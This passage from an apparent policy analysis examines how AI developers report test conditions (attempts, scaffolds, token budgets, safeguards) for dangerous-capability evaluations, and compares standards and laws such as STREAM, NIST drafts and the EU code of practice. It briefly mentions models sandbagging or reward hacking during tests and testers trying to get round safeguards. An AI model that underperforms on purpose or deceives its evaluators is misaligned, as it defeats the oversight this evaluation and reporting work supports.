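A developer may reply that the details are too sensitive to publish. The reader can then ask whether an independent evaluator has seen them and will publicly confirm that the elicitation was sound, as Reed and colleagues recommend. A named evaluator's description of what they checked is much more useful than a general statement that outside experts took part. Without the details or such a confirmation, the reader should treat the rule-out claim as unproven. A high score on the same test can still count as evidence that the model is capable.

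Suppose a model card contains this passage: "The model solved 21 of 60 hacking challenges, short of the 30 that would call for extra safeguards. We applied scaffolding and custom training where relevant." The passage gives a score, a threshold and a conclusion, but not the number of attempts or the token limit. Because of the words "where relevant", the second sentence may not apply to this test.

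The card omits the number of attempts, which is enough to put its conclusion in doubt. The model left 39 challenges unsolved. If it had only one attempt at each, and a 3% chance of solving each of those 39 on any further attempt, nine more attempts per challenge would add about nine successes and bring the total to 30. The 3% is only an assumption, but nothing in the card rules it out. The reader can therefore accept that the model solves at least 21 of the challenges, provided it didn't cheat, but not that it falls short of the threshold.

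The reader should first ask how many attempts the model had and how many new tasks the last few attempts solved. If the developer replies that the model solved 21 tasks in total over ten attempts and that the last five attempts solved no new tasks, the claim that the model is below the threshold becomes much stronger, and the reader should next ask about the scaffold and token limit. If the developer replies that the model had only one attempt, the developer should either run more or withdraw the claim.

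## Why test conditions are left out

Reuel and colleagues point out that when an evaluator omits a test setting, a reader can't tell whether the omission was deliberate or nobody recorded the setting. The reason affects the remedy, because a checklist would help a developer who forgot a setting but not one who wanted to keep it secret.

Most of the usual explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. Even Reed and colleagues, who studied three model cards closely, offer their explanations only as possibilities.

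### Release schedules and divided work

According to McCaslin and colleagues, testing often involves many in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure. The person who writes the card may receive a score from each team and never open the log that contains the token limit.

There is fairly good evidence that the work is rushed. McCaslin and colleagues cite press reports of hurried testing. For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who design, run or study evaluations. Three described a tension between the time an evaluation needs and commercial pressure to release quickly. Another gave lack of time as one reason why details about how organisations select and train evaluators are missing. No interviewee directly linked haste to unreported token limits or scaffolds, so that link is an inference.

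Lack of time also explains some omissions better than others. A team may not have time for the extra runs an ablation requires, but naming the tools takes one line. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for their own standard and found that many of its criteria needed only a few sentences. Developers can also add or correct settings in a card after the release. Anthropic corrected the token budget in its Opus 4.8 card six days after release.

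Documents from one company may vary so much because different teams work on them. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they explained the context of their tests, using a scale from 0 to 2. The average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. These documents covered different models and included both papers and a card, which could also explain the variation.

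### A format made for simpler models

Mitchell and colleagues designed the original model card for systems such as face detectors, which take an input and return an answer. The card had no section for tools, scaffolds or token budgets.

Reuel and colleagues criticise a similar problem in leaderboards and current cards, which often reduce a result to a model, a benchmark and a score. In their example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" means accuracy on the "advanced-math" part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Readers can't tell from the short version which questions the model answered.

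The well-documented limits of the format explain little about why current cards leave out test conditions. A 232-page card has room to state a token limit, and developers often report the number of attempts for hacking tests but not for biology tests in the same card. The format better explains gaps in leaderboards and launch tables.

### No agreed list of fields

In 2025, McCaslin's group and Staufer's group each wrote that the field had no established reporting standard. Without one, each team has to decide what readers need. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may not have thought some details were important, which is plausible for the cards from spring 2025.

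The lack of a list of what to report is a weaker explanation now that several lists exist. Reuel and colleagues compare their proposal with fifteen other documentation formats and evaluation tools. In its May 2026 guidance for outside testers, OpenAI asks them to report the scaffold, tools, elicitation guidance, budget, token use, cost and time, and to explain why the set-up is a credible proxy for the claimed capability. It also asks them to label any comparison between systems run in different optimised set-ups.

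In September, however, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra mixed ARC-AGI-3 scores from two scaffolds without making that clear. The guidance didn't formally cover OpenAI's own launch posts, but the company already knew which details mattered, so the lack of a list of what to report can't explain this omission.

New reporting forms may not help much. According to Reuel and colleagues, filling them in by hand duplicates work that already goes into model cards, and few developers have adopted such forms in the past.

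### Trade secrets and headline numbers

A good scaffold can raise scores on long tasks by tens of points, and a competitor could copy it from a detailed description. Reed and colleagues suggest that commercial value may be one reason developers withhold elicitation details, but they don't cite a developer who gave this reason. Commercial value could explain why a card omits prompts or scaffold design, but it's a poor explanation for omitting the number of attempts. Developers also publish scaffold details when these make a model look better, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

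A single number is also easier to advertise and repeat. A headline has room for "Astra scored 99.9%" but not for the scaffold, effort level and cost. Staufer and colleagues' interviewees reported that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level, because they lack time and technical background. All the policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers need clear takeaways. A developer may therefore drop the conditions partly to make a card readable, although a short summary followed by a full table would serve both policymakers and readers who want the details.

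*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers may disclose selectively to look good. It also discusses "safetywashing", where a company publishes information that makes a model look safe but does little to make it safer. Developers have these incentives, but incentives alone don't show why a particular card lacks a particular field.

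### The case for withholding details

The strongest argument for withholding elicitation details is that they are instructions for getting more out of a model. If a developer published the prompts and workflow that led a model to solve a difficult step in making a pathogen, an attacker could copy them. A scaffold built for one model often works with others, so fixing the first model wouldn't remove the danger. Publication could also alert attackers to a kind of misuse they hadn't considered. Publishing a method could contribute to many deaths, which is a worse outcome than a less convincing model card.

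The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, bases its reporting advice on this concern. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the information from a biological safety test into three tiers.

| Tier | What the evaluator shares | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The research question, general methods, models tested, participants' backgrounds, safe example tasks, main findings and limitations, plus full methods and results for public benchmarks | The public |
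| 2 | Detailed threat models, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of results, and "model enhancements" such as scaffolding and fine-tuning | Trusted networks, including government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors |
| 3 | Specific vulnerabilities, private datasets, and the training data used to improve a model's biology scores | Those responsible for safeguarding the model, such as its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies |

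Some items can move between tiers depending on the results. For instance, an evaluator who finds a vulnerability may share it more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

Most elicitation details fall under "model enhancements" in Tier 2. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted evaluators to publish these details, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in Tier 1. The Forum recommends sharing information widely only when there is high confidence that it's safe, so when experts disagree, the default is not to share it widely. The Forum's members are AI developers, who may also have commercial reasons to prefer secrecy.

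The Forum allows evaluators to publish the hours they spent on elicitation and general principles such as tool use. Its summary table is less clear, because it puts even "high-level model enhancements" in Tier 2. A developer could use that entry to justify publishing almost nothing about elicitation. But for public benchmarks, the Forum recommends reporting the methods in full, which should include the tools and budget.

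Some experts also told the Forum that evaluators should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a capability. This seems right, because outsiders need to check how hard the evaluators tried. Publishing the method is also less risky when it failed to produce the dangerous result, although the same method might succeed with a later model.

### Which details could help an attacker

Publishing a detail about a test is hazardous if it gives an attacker something they couldn't easily work out or buy. Most details of the elicitation conditions don't, so they are safe to publish.

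| Detail | What an attacker could learn | A reasonable way to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort, ordinary tools and internet access | Almost nothing, because customers can choose these settings themselves | In full |
| Token limit, attempts and cost | Roughly how much persistence pays off | In full, unless the result reveals a cheap route to serious harm |
| A public scaffold | Little, because the attacker can download it | Name and version |
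| Ablations | Which addition helped most | The size of the change, with a general description of the addition if it is sensitive |
| Domain prompts and specialised workflows | Expert knowledge about which steps to take and in what order | A redacted version in public and the full version in confidence |
| Fine-tuning for a dangerous subject | How to repeat the improvement on an open model | The general type and amount of training in public, and the rest in confidence |
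| Ways around safeguards | A working attack, at least until the developer fixes it | The hours spent and number of methods in public, and the methods in confidence |

McCaslin and colleagues also considered ordinary test settings suitable to report. They consulted biosecurity experts and people familiar with testing at major AI companies, and changed or removed criteria that these reviewers considered potentially sensitive. Their standard still includes criteria for reporting tools, scaffolding, sampling methods and resource limits. Its example of good reporting names three scientific databases and gives a limit of 16,384 tokens per response.

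This is expert judgement, and neither McCaslin's group nor the Forum measured how much a disclosure would help an attacker. But the burden of proof shouldn't be the same for every detail. A developer who sells a model with a search tool can't plausibly argue that it would be dangerous to disclose that a test used search. The argument for withholding a prompt that took virologists several weeks to write is much stronger.

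### Redaction and outside attestation

A developer can often remove the dangerous part of a prompt and publish the rest. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, the evaluator hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows what kind of answer the model had to give and says the question was about average in difficulty. Staufer and colleagues note that companies already redact proprietary information from documents when they first sell shares to the public. If the whole method is sensitive, however, redaction leaves too little for readers to judge.

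In that case, the developer can give the full details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, which then publishes a statement about them, called an attestation. Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, the developer must say in the card which information it shared, and the independent party must provide a statement relevant to that information.

Reed and colleagues gave credit for such attestations when developers withheld details as sensitive. None of the three model cards they studied met the criterion on elicitation techniques, so it seems no developer used an attestation in place of details about those techniques.

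Outside review is practical, and developers have shown that they can share sensitive methods for it. OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them. Over several weeks, it shared records of the test runs and details of the fine-tuning with outside assessors, who recommended improvements. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to METR's reviews of developers' risk assessments and its evaluations of models, including one of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with the developer in September 2026. However, an evaluator who reviews a risk assessment hasn't necessarily checked the scaffold and budget behind each test.

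An attestation is only as reliable as the organisation that provides it. Staufer and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that outside auditors can access proprietary models only if developers agree. An auditor who wants to be invited back may hesitate to criticise. Only 3 of the 20 reports Staufer and colleagues examined disclosed how the organisation or auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even those mostly described the people who provided human baselines. A useful attestation should therefore state who paid for the review, how long it took, what the reviewers saw and whether they found an easy way to raise the score.

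Reviewers can check more if they have the model as well as the documents. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) recommend giving government institutes tightly secured access to models without their safeguards. An institute could then rerun some of the tests with a better scaffold and, if the score rose sharply, report the rise without publishing the scaffold.

### Comparing a private scaffold with an open one

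A developer can also give evidence that a secret scaffold is strong without revealing how it works. To do this, the developer runs the same model in the secret scaffold and in a well-known open one, using the same public test and budget, and publishes both scores.

Suppose the test has 100 harmless biology tasks. The private scaffold solves 20 that the open one fails, and fails 6 that the open one solves. Its net gain is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, so it is very likely better on tasks of this kind. If the two scores were about equal, readers would have no reason to think the private scaffold added much.

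This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the open scaffold may be poor, as CORE-Agent was for GPT-5.4, so the developer should choose one that already works well with the model. Second, the private scaffold may help on the public test but not on the test of dangerous capabilities. Using public tasks that require similar skills reduces this problem, but an independent reviewer would still have to check that the developer used the same scaffold in both tests.

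### Uneven elicitation

A developer has reasons to try hard to get a model's best performance on the benchmarks it reports at launch, and to try less hard on tests for dangerous capabilities. A high coding score attracts customers, while a high score on a biological weapons test may require expensive safeguards or delay the release.

McCaslin and colleagues cite research which found that companies used selective methods in ordinary benchmarks, such as testing several versions of a model to fit particular benchmarks or comparing their models with competitors' outdated scores. They warn that similar problems could arise in safety testing, but don't claim to have found them there. They also describe companies cheating on safety tests in other industries, such as Volkswagen's manipulation of its diesel emissions tests, but these cases aren't evidence that AI developers cheat.

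The safeguards active during a test can make elicitation uneven even if the developer uses the same settings throughout. A filter that blocks dangerous biology may lower the score on a weapons test without affecting the score on a mathematics test. Bowen and colleagues found that Google's card for Gemini 1.5, an older model, reported tests of dangerous capabilities only with safeguards in place. Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, while OpenAI reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Reporting only results with safeguards could have made Gemini 1.5 look less capable of causing harm, but Bowen and colleagues don't show that Google did so for that reason.

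Other cards include choices that a developer trying to keep every danger score low would not have made. For o3, OpenAI used an easier answer format on the virology test, though it used a harder one on ProtocolQA. Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts on hacking challenges, which is generous for a danger test.

None of these cases shows that a developer deliberately used weaker elicitation in its danger tests than in its advertised benchmarks. Reed and colleagues looked only at chemical and biological tests, so they couldn't make that comparison. Different conditions within a card may be legitimate, since some tests need tools and others don't. Establishing intent would require stronger evidence, such as internal records showing that a developer obtained a high danger score and published a lower one from a weaker set-up.

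The incentive also varies between tests. OpenAI already treats its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and hacking, so lower scores in those areas would help it little unless they were low enough to reverse that decision. The incentive is stronger where a developer still claims its models are below a threshold, as OpenAI does for AI self-improvement.

Readers can ask for better evidence without proving intent. If a developer advertises a coding score achieved with a scaffold that uses compaction and a large token budget, it should at least try that set-up on its hacking and AI research tests and publish the difference in results. For biology, it should try the reasoning settings and search tools behind its advertised science results, using stored pages if live access is too risky. The advertised set-up won't always be the best one for testing dangerous capabilities, but a developer that uses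 a weaker one should explain why.

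## What disclosure standards and laws ask for

Whether a developer has to explain its test set-up depends on the standards it follows and the laws that apply to it. These can require the developer to elicit a model's capabilities well and to publish how it did so. A developer could meet either duty without meeting the other. The voluntary standards of 2025 and 2026 deal mostly with publication. The European Union's code of practice also sets a standard for elicitation, but a regulator receives most of the detail and the public gets only a summary.

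### How STREAM grades elicitation

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, has the most precise criteria. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups. A model card gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, half a point if it meets only the stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. Three criteria cover elicitation, and a fourth, in the group on model performance, covers ablations.

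| Criterion | Minimum, for half a point | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether each had all its safeguards or fewer | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their capability differs from the released model's |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active in each test, and whether testers tried to get round them or used a model modified to have fewer | How hard the testers tried, for example in hours, or why they didn't try; how far refusals affected the test |
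| Elicitation techniques | How testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, whether it had tools or a scaffold, and any fine-tuning | Much more detail, including how testers designed the prompts, what data they used for fine-tuning, the limits on tokens or time, and settings such as temperature |
| Ablations | Results under at least one major variation relevant to safety, or a statement that the developer ran none | Clear summary statistics for each variation, or an explanation of why there were none |

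The second criterion matters because safeguards can raise or lower a score. McCaslin and colleagues cite two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's card for o1 in which the version with safeguards outscored the version without them. They therefore think developers should ideally test both versions.

For the third criterion, a developer that used a public scaffold only has to name it. In tests where the model acts as an agent, the minimum also includes a description of the scaffold, the tools and the environment the model worked in. Developers can keep sensitive methods out of the card if an independent party vouches for those methods.

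All other information has to be in the card itself. If a developer gives its token limit only in a linked technical report, the card gets no credit for it. This strictness seems reasonable, because readers of Google DeepMind's 2025 cards would have missed several details that the company had published elsewhere.

STREAM's sample entries show how good disclosure can reveal problems that readers couldn't otherwise see. In the sample for elicitation techniques, an imaginary developer generates five answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one. For questions that scored low, it then generates up to three more. This is defensible if the aim is to find out whether the model can ever produce a dangerous answer. But it would exaggerate how often a user gets one, because an ordinary user couldn't select answers by score and only the low-scoring questions get extra attempts.

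The sample ablation also has a weakness, because its last step changes two things at once. The imaginary model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% when the developer also raises the token and time limits and takes the best of five answers. A reader can't tell how much of the final 11-point gain came from the larger budget, so developers who copy this layout should add a row that changes only the budget. The first gain, of 5.3 points, may be chance. Based on the published confidence intervals, its standard error is about 3.6 points if the runs were independent.

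### What STREAM leaves out

STREAM's first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues didn't design it for red-teaming, in which people attack a model's safeguards, or for studies of how much a model helps human participants. They expect that extending it to tests of hacking and AI self-improvement would be fairly easy. The standard doesn't yet formally cover those tests, on which scaffolds and token budgets have had some of their largest effects.

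It also grades only the reporting of a test, so a card can earn full marks for a badly flawed evaluation as long as it gives readers enough information to find the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

A model card can earn half a point on elicitation techniques without stating any budget, because developers have to disclose their limits on tokens and time only for full credit. This is questionable, since a larger budget alone can turn a failure into a success, as AISI found on its simulated company network. The standard also has no requirement for reasoning effort and covers internet access only by giving web search as an example of a tool, and these omissions matter more now than when it came out.

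A card's total score can also hide missing information about elicitation. For a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, 20 of the 28 criteria apply, because the rest concern graders or tests without such a baseline. A card that omitted everything covered by the four criteria on elicitation and ablations could still score 16 out of 20, or 80%. Readers assessing a rule-out claim should look at those four grades separately.

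### Guidance for outside evaluators

OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators fills some of these gaps. OpenAI wants reports to cover the claim, the content of the evaluation, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. The tested system includes the reasoning setting, tool access, scaffold and safeguards as well as the model. The budget covers turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost. Under validity checks, evaluators explain how they looked for problems such as reward hacking, leaked answers and sandbagging, and how confirmed cases changed the score. STREAM has no equivalent for most of these checks.

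The list also has weaknesses. It doesn't include ablations, although OpenAI separately asks evaluators to say when a score is still rising with the budget. Evaluators can withhold any item over "security or confidentiality concerns", and OpenAI doesn't ask for an independent party to confirm what they withhold. The guidance is for outside evaluators, and OpenAI doesn't commit in the post to following the list in its own model cards.

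The US government's effort is broader and less settled. On 30 January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, with comments open until 31 March. CAISI, part of the federal standards agency NIST, wrote the draft based on its experience testing models with American companies.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft says evaluators should document test settings, share details and data, and qualify their claims. It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Smith's trade press article *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that CAISI considers the decision about internet access particularly consequential because access can expose answers.

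The Princeton researchers would make several runs per task a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a choice between cost and certainty. In their own research, they ran each task five times. Two models with the same average can behave very differently, because one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails different tasks each time.

Readers need results for each task to tell two such models apart. The draft suggests that evaluators consider reporting these results, and the Princeton researchers would also have evaluators report how much results vary between runs.

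*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan. Its July document still linked to the initial draft of NIST AI 800-2, so NIST had probably not finalized it by then.

The network asks evaluators to report reasoning effort alongside the results, and to document whether safeguards were on and justify that choice. They should also record each change made during elicitation, with the reason for it and its effect on the score. This record would help readers judge a rule-out claim, since it shows how hard the evaluators tried and whether they were still finding improvements when they stopped.

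The document also lists the company that serves the model, a detail the other lists don't single out. Several companies may run the same open model, and some compress it or reduce how much text it can read at once, so a low score may come from a degraded copy. Evaluators should name the provider and compare early results with published scores.

The network suggests using 70–80% of the test items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a test with 33 questions, like Anthropic's private set on biological weapons, that would leave at most ten for the final run, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more, so evaluators should report the size of each set as well as the split.

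The document does not cover agentic tests, although many of its practices apply to them. It refers evaluators to the NIST draft, METR and academic work for scaffold design and sandboxes. An evaluator who follows it closely could therefore report a question-and-answer test thoroughly but still have no agreed format for describing an agentic test, such as a hacking test.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, is more general. It lists five minimum items: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The settings should be detailed enough for others to replicate the test or relate it to their own use. The post mentions temperature and prompts as examples, but not reasoning effort, scaffolds or token limits.

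ISED is more specific about statistics and conflicts of interest. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so it may be as good as one that answers 87. ISED also says evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer. It would give the public, trusted institutions and the developer different amounts of detail, much as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers do.

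### Records that software can read

People following written guidance have to type the settings into a report themselves. Every Eval Ever, a shared database and format for test results, takes much of this information directly from testing software. It has converters for several common programs, including Inspect, which AISI developed. Reuel and colleagues draw on the database for the test results in their Evaluation Cards.

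The format has fields for temperature, maximum output length, the prompt template and reasoning. It also records whether the developer, an outside evaluator or both together produced the result. Each score is tied to a specific metric and part of a benchmark, so scores that share only a benchmark's name don't look comparable. Evaluators can leave fields empty and still publish a record.

This flexibility makes the system easier to adopt, but an incomplete record doesn't help readers much. Reuel and colleagues also left out decisions that rarely appear in published documents, such as pilot runs and changes made during a test, which they expect evaluators to record in other systems. An Evaluation Card could therefore describe the final scaffold without showing that the tester tried only one. That may be enough for a claim about ordinary use, but a rule-out claim also needs the history of pilot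 runs and changes.

The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind Evaluation Cards, marks results as "verified" if an organisation submits them through its own Hugging Face account. The mark shows who submitted a result but doesn't show that anyone has checked the score or the settings.

The similarly named EvalCards, from Dhar and colleagues, are one-page summaries for human readers, with basic facts such as the metric and the prompting method. One page is convenient for comparing simple benchmarks but too short to fully describe a long agentic test.

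Audit Cards, from Staufer and colleagues, deal with the people and institutions behind a test. They cover the auditors' identity, the scope and method, access to resources, the integrity of the process, and review. An Audit Card could show that an evaluator had only a week with a model, which might explain a poor scaffold, but it doesn't replace a description of the scaffold.

### The standards compared

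The table compares what the guidance asks for on each part of the elicitation condition and on ablations. For Evaluation Cards, it shows what the automatic check for missing settings covers. The NIST draft isn't in the table because the announcement and comments don't give its full list of settings.

| Field | STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | OpenAI's list | International Network | Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | ISED |
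|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | No separate field for effort | Reasoning setting | Reasoning effort, reported with the results | Space in the record, but not in the basic check | Only under general settings |
| Tools | Yes, for half credit | Yes | Outside its scope for agentic tests | Not checked | Not named |
| Internet access | Web search, as an example of a tool | No separate field | Advice to turn it off where it isn't essential | Not checked | Not named |
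| Scaffold | Yes, for half credit | Yes | Outside its scope | Checked for agentic tests | Not named |
| Budget | Limits on tokens or time, for full credit | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost | Number of trials per item | Output length, and run limits for agentic tests | Not named |
| Ablations | Results, or a statement that there were none | Not listed | A record of each change and its effect | Not checked | Not named |
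| Safeguards | Active safeguards and attempts to bypass them | Active safeguards | Whether they were on, and why | Not checked | Advice on withholding ways around them |

Internet access has the weakest coverage, and none of the five gives it a separate reporting field. A developer could follow several of these lists and still leave readers unsure whether the model could access live websites, stored pages or neither.

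The standards also differ on how to show that elicitation was adequate. OpenAI asks evaluators to explain why their set-up is a credible stand-in for the capability they claim to measure. STREAM calls for the methods and any ablations, so that readers can judge for themselves. This seems better for outsiders, because an explanation is easy to write and hard to check without results from another set-up. OpenAI's list covers the budget better, so a developer that reported both STREAM's ablations and OpenAI's budget fields would cover most of what a reader needs.

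### The European code of practice

Unlike these standards, the EU's AI Act is binding. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, keep technical documentation of the evaluations, and provide it to the European Commission's AI Office on request.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these developers a detailed way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

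The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that results must be sound, apply beyond the test and be repeatable.

Appendix 3.2 of the code, on elicitation, requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Examples include fine-tuning the model and adjusting its prompts, tools, scaffold and test-time compute.

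The appendix also requires elicitation to match, at a minimum, both what relevant malicious users could realistically do and how people are expected to use the model, including its likely scaffold and tools. These two minimums correspond roughly to the strong-elicitation and ordinary-use standards that evaluators debate. The code requires both where both are relevant, which is sensible because a novice with a good commercial product may get further than an expert with a bare model.

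The code doesn't quantify either level. A developer has to decide whether a malicious user could afford $1,000 or $1 million, and the state of the art changes every few months. The AI Office could probably challenge a test with no tools more easily than one with a slightly inferior scaffold.

A developer that has signed the code normally has to give the AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model. Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain the results of all evaluations relevant to the model's systemic risks. It must also describe how the developer ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and how scores compare across model versions and test settings. The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

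This is close to what a careful reader would want. Comparisons across settings can work as ablations, and the samples may reveal refusals or broken tools, but five samples are too few to rule out a common fault. A fault that affects 20% of runs would be absent from five random samples about a third of the time, though the AI Office can ask for more.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove information that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The summary must describe the risk assessment's results and the safeguards at a high level, but the code doesn't list scaffolds or token limits among the required contents. A developer could therefore give the AI Office a full account of its elicitation and tell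 the public only that it used strong methods.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, and test a model itself if the documents aren't sufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can also order a developer to correct a breach. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and these fines also apply to supplying incorrect or misleading information. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

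These powers matter most for the duty to elicit well. A regulator with access to the model can learn far more by running a disputed test with a larger budget or a better scaffold than by reading another page of description. But the Commission must protect trade secrets, and nothing in its enforcement powers obliges it to publish the test conditions it obtains. The public may therefore learn that a developer broke the rules without learning, for example, what token limit it failed to report.

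### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, defined by the amount of computation used in training. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include this information in a model card.

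The law doesn't require developers to state the reasoning effort, tools, scaffold or budget behind a score, and it doesn't set a standard for elicitation. A card that summarises a risk assessment in a few paragraphs could comply without giving any of the conditions in the table above.

Two other provisions could still affect elicitation indirectly. Large developers have to follow their own published frameworks, so a specific promise about elicitation might become enforceable, though a vague aim to approximate skilled attackers would be harder to enforce. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could violate this rule by claiming to have ruled out a danger while hiding a much higher score, but probably not by leaving out a token limit, unless the omission made its claim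 misleading.

Developers can redact a published document to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers then know that something was removed. But this helps only with details the developer would otherwise have included, and the law doesn't require developers to report test conditions.

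The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for a third party to replicate the procedure. Such a record would have to include the scaffold, tools and budget, but developers would not have had to publish it. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law and seem to have removed the replication requirement. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

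The state laws therefore give developers a reason to publish something about their tests, but largely let them decide how much technical detail to include. A short rule could require developers to report the full elicitation settings for any test they use to rule out a capability. This would add little work, since developers need those settings to run the test.

### Objections to reporting standards

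Critics of checklists worry that developers will learn to fill them in without testing their models any better. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming. A developer could present an impressive list of a dozen elicitation techniques without having applied any of them seriously.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For instance, they ask what relevant experience the question-writers had, not just how the developer made the test. They also had five people grade two real model cards using a near-final draft of the criteria, which they then clarified. This makes empty answers easier to spot, but not false ones. Ablations and transcripts are harder to fake convincingly, and an outside evaluator with access to the model can rerun the test.

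The objection is a good reason not to treat a checklist score as a safety rating. The fields are still worth filling in, because readers can criticise a weak set-up only if the developer describes it.

Fixed fields also go out of date. STREAM includes temperature, which some recent models no longer let users set, but has no separate field for reasoning effort. A list written today might omit what matters most next year, just as one from a few years ago would have omitted compaction. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard version 1 and expect to revise it. The EU's code handles this by referring to the state of the art instead of specifying particular techniques.

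Both approaches have drawbacks. Revisions take time, and open wording invites vague statements such as "we used scaffolding where relevant". A workable compromise is to keep a few lasting fields, such as tools and budget, and add an open question about any other setting that substantially changed the score. Developers would have to answer that question with a measured difference, which would make a vague answer harder to give.

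The third complaint is that there are too many standards. Reuel and colleagues list fifteen related formats and tools besides their own, and in August NIST (2026) opened comments on another draft, NIST AI 200-2, whose intended readers include users of evaluation reports. Different names add to the confusion, since NIST AI 800-2 uses "performance optimisation" for what the international network calls capability elicitation. A developer might also pick whichever standard requires the least.

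The government documents overlap considerably. NIST (2026) reported in February that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft. The network then built its document on that draft, and ISED describes its own proposals as consistent with both. Most of the standards also require the same facts, so the duplication is manageable for an evaluator who saves a complete log and fills in several forms from it. The gap in coverage of agentic tests is more serious, because STREAM covers only chemistry and biology and the network's document excludes agentic tests.

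### Evidence of adoption

The evidence that the standards influence one another is stronger than the evidence that they have changed model cards. The three cards that Reed and colleagues graded predate STREAM, so they can't show whether developers follow it. Good entries in later cards don't prove that developers have adopted it either. For example, Anthropic's 2026 account of its tests on Humanity's Last Exam would meet much of the criterion on elicitation techniques, but it could easily reflect the company's existing practice.

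Shared records have attracted more visible participation. Thirty organisations had contributed results to the collection behind Evaluation Cards when Reuel and colleagues analysed it, but the median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation their system checks for. That figure covers documentation of the benchmarks themselves as well as reporting of test runs, so it doesn't measure how well developers write model cards.

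Developers have made their clearest commitments under the EU code. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral had signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on elicitation, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories commit to writing the Model Report, but outsiders can't easily check what they put in it.

Reporting standards have spread further in academic machine learning. McCaslin and colleagues cite the reproducibility checklist that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019 as perhaps the most successful example. A conference can make authors complete a checklist before it considers their paper, whereas a developer can publish a model card without anyone else approving its contents. Large customers, including governments, could apply similar pressure by asking for the elicitation condition before they buy a model.

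## A worked disclosure for one evaluation

The sample entries that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for their standard cover only chemistry and biology. The example below is a similar entry for a hacking test. The developer, models and results are invented.

A developer wants to know whether its new model, Larch, could break into ordinary business software without expert help. It has 100 security exercises, each built on a different program, and Larch solves one by retrieving a hidden file. Before testing, the developer declares that a score below 50% will rule out this capability. It then runs Larch once on each exercise under each of six conditions.

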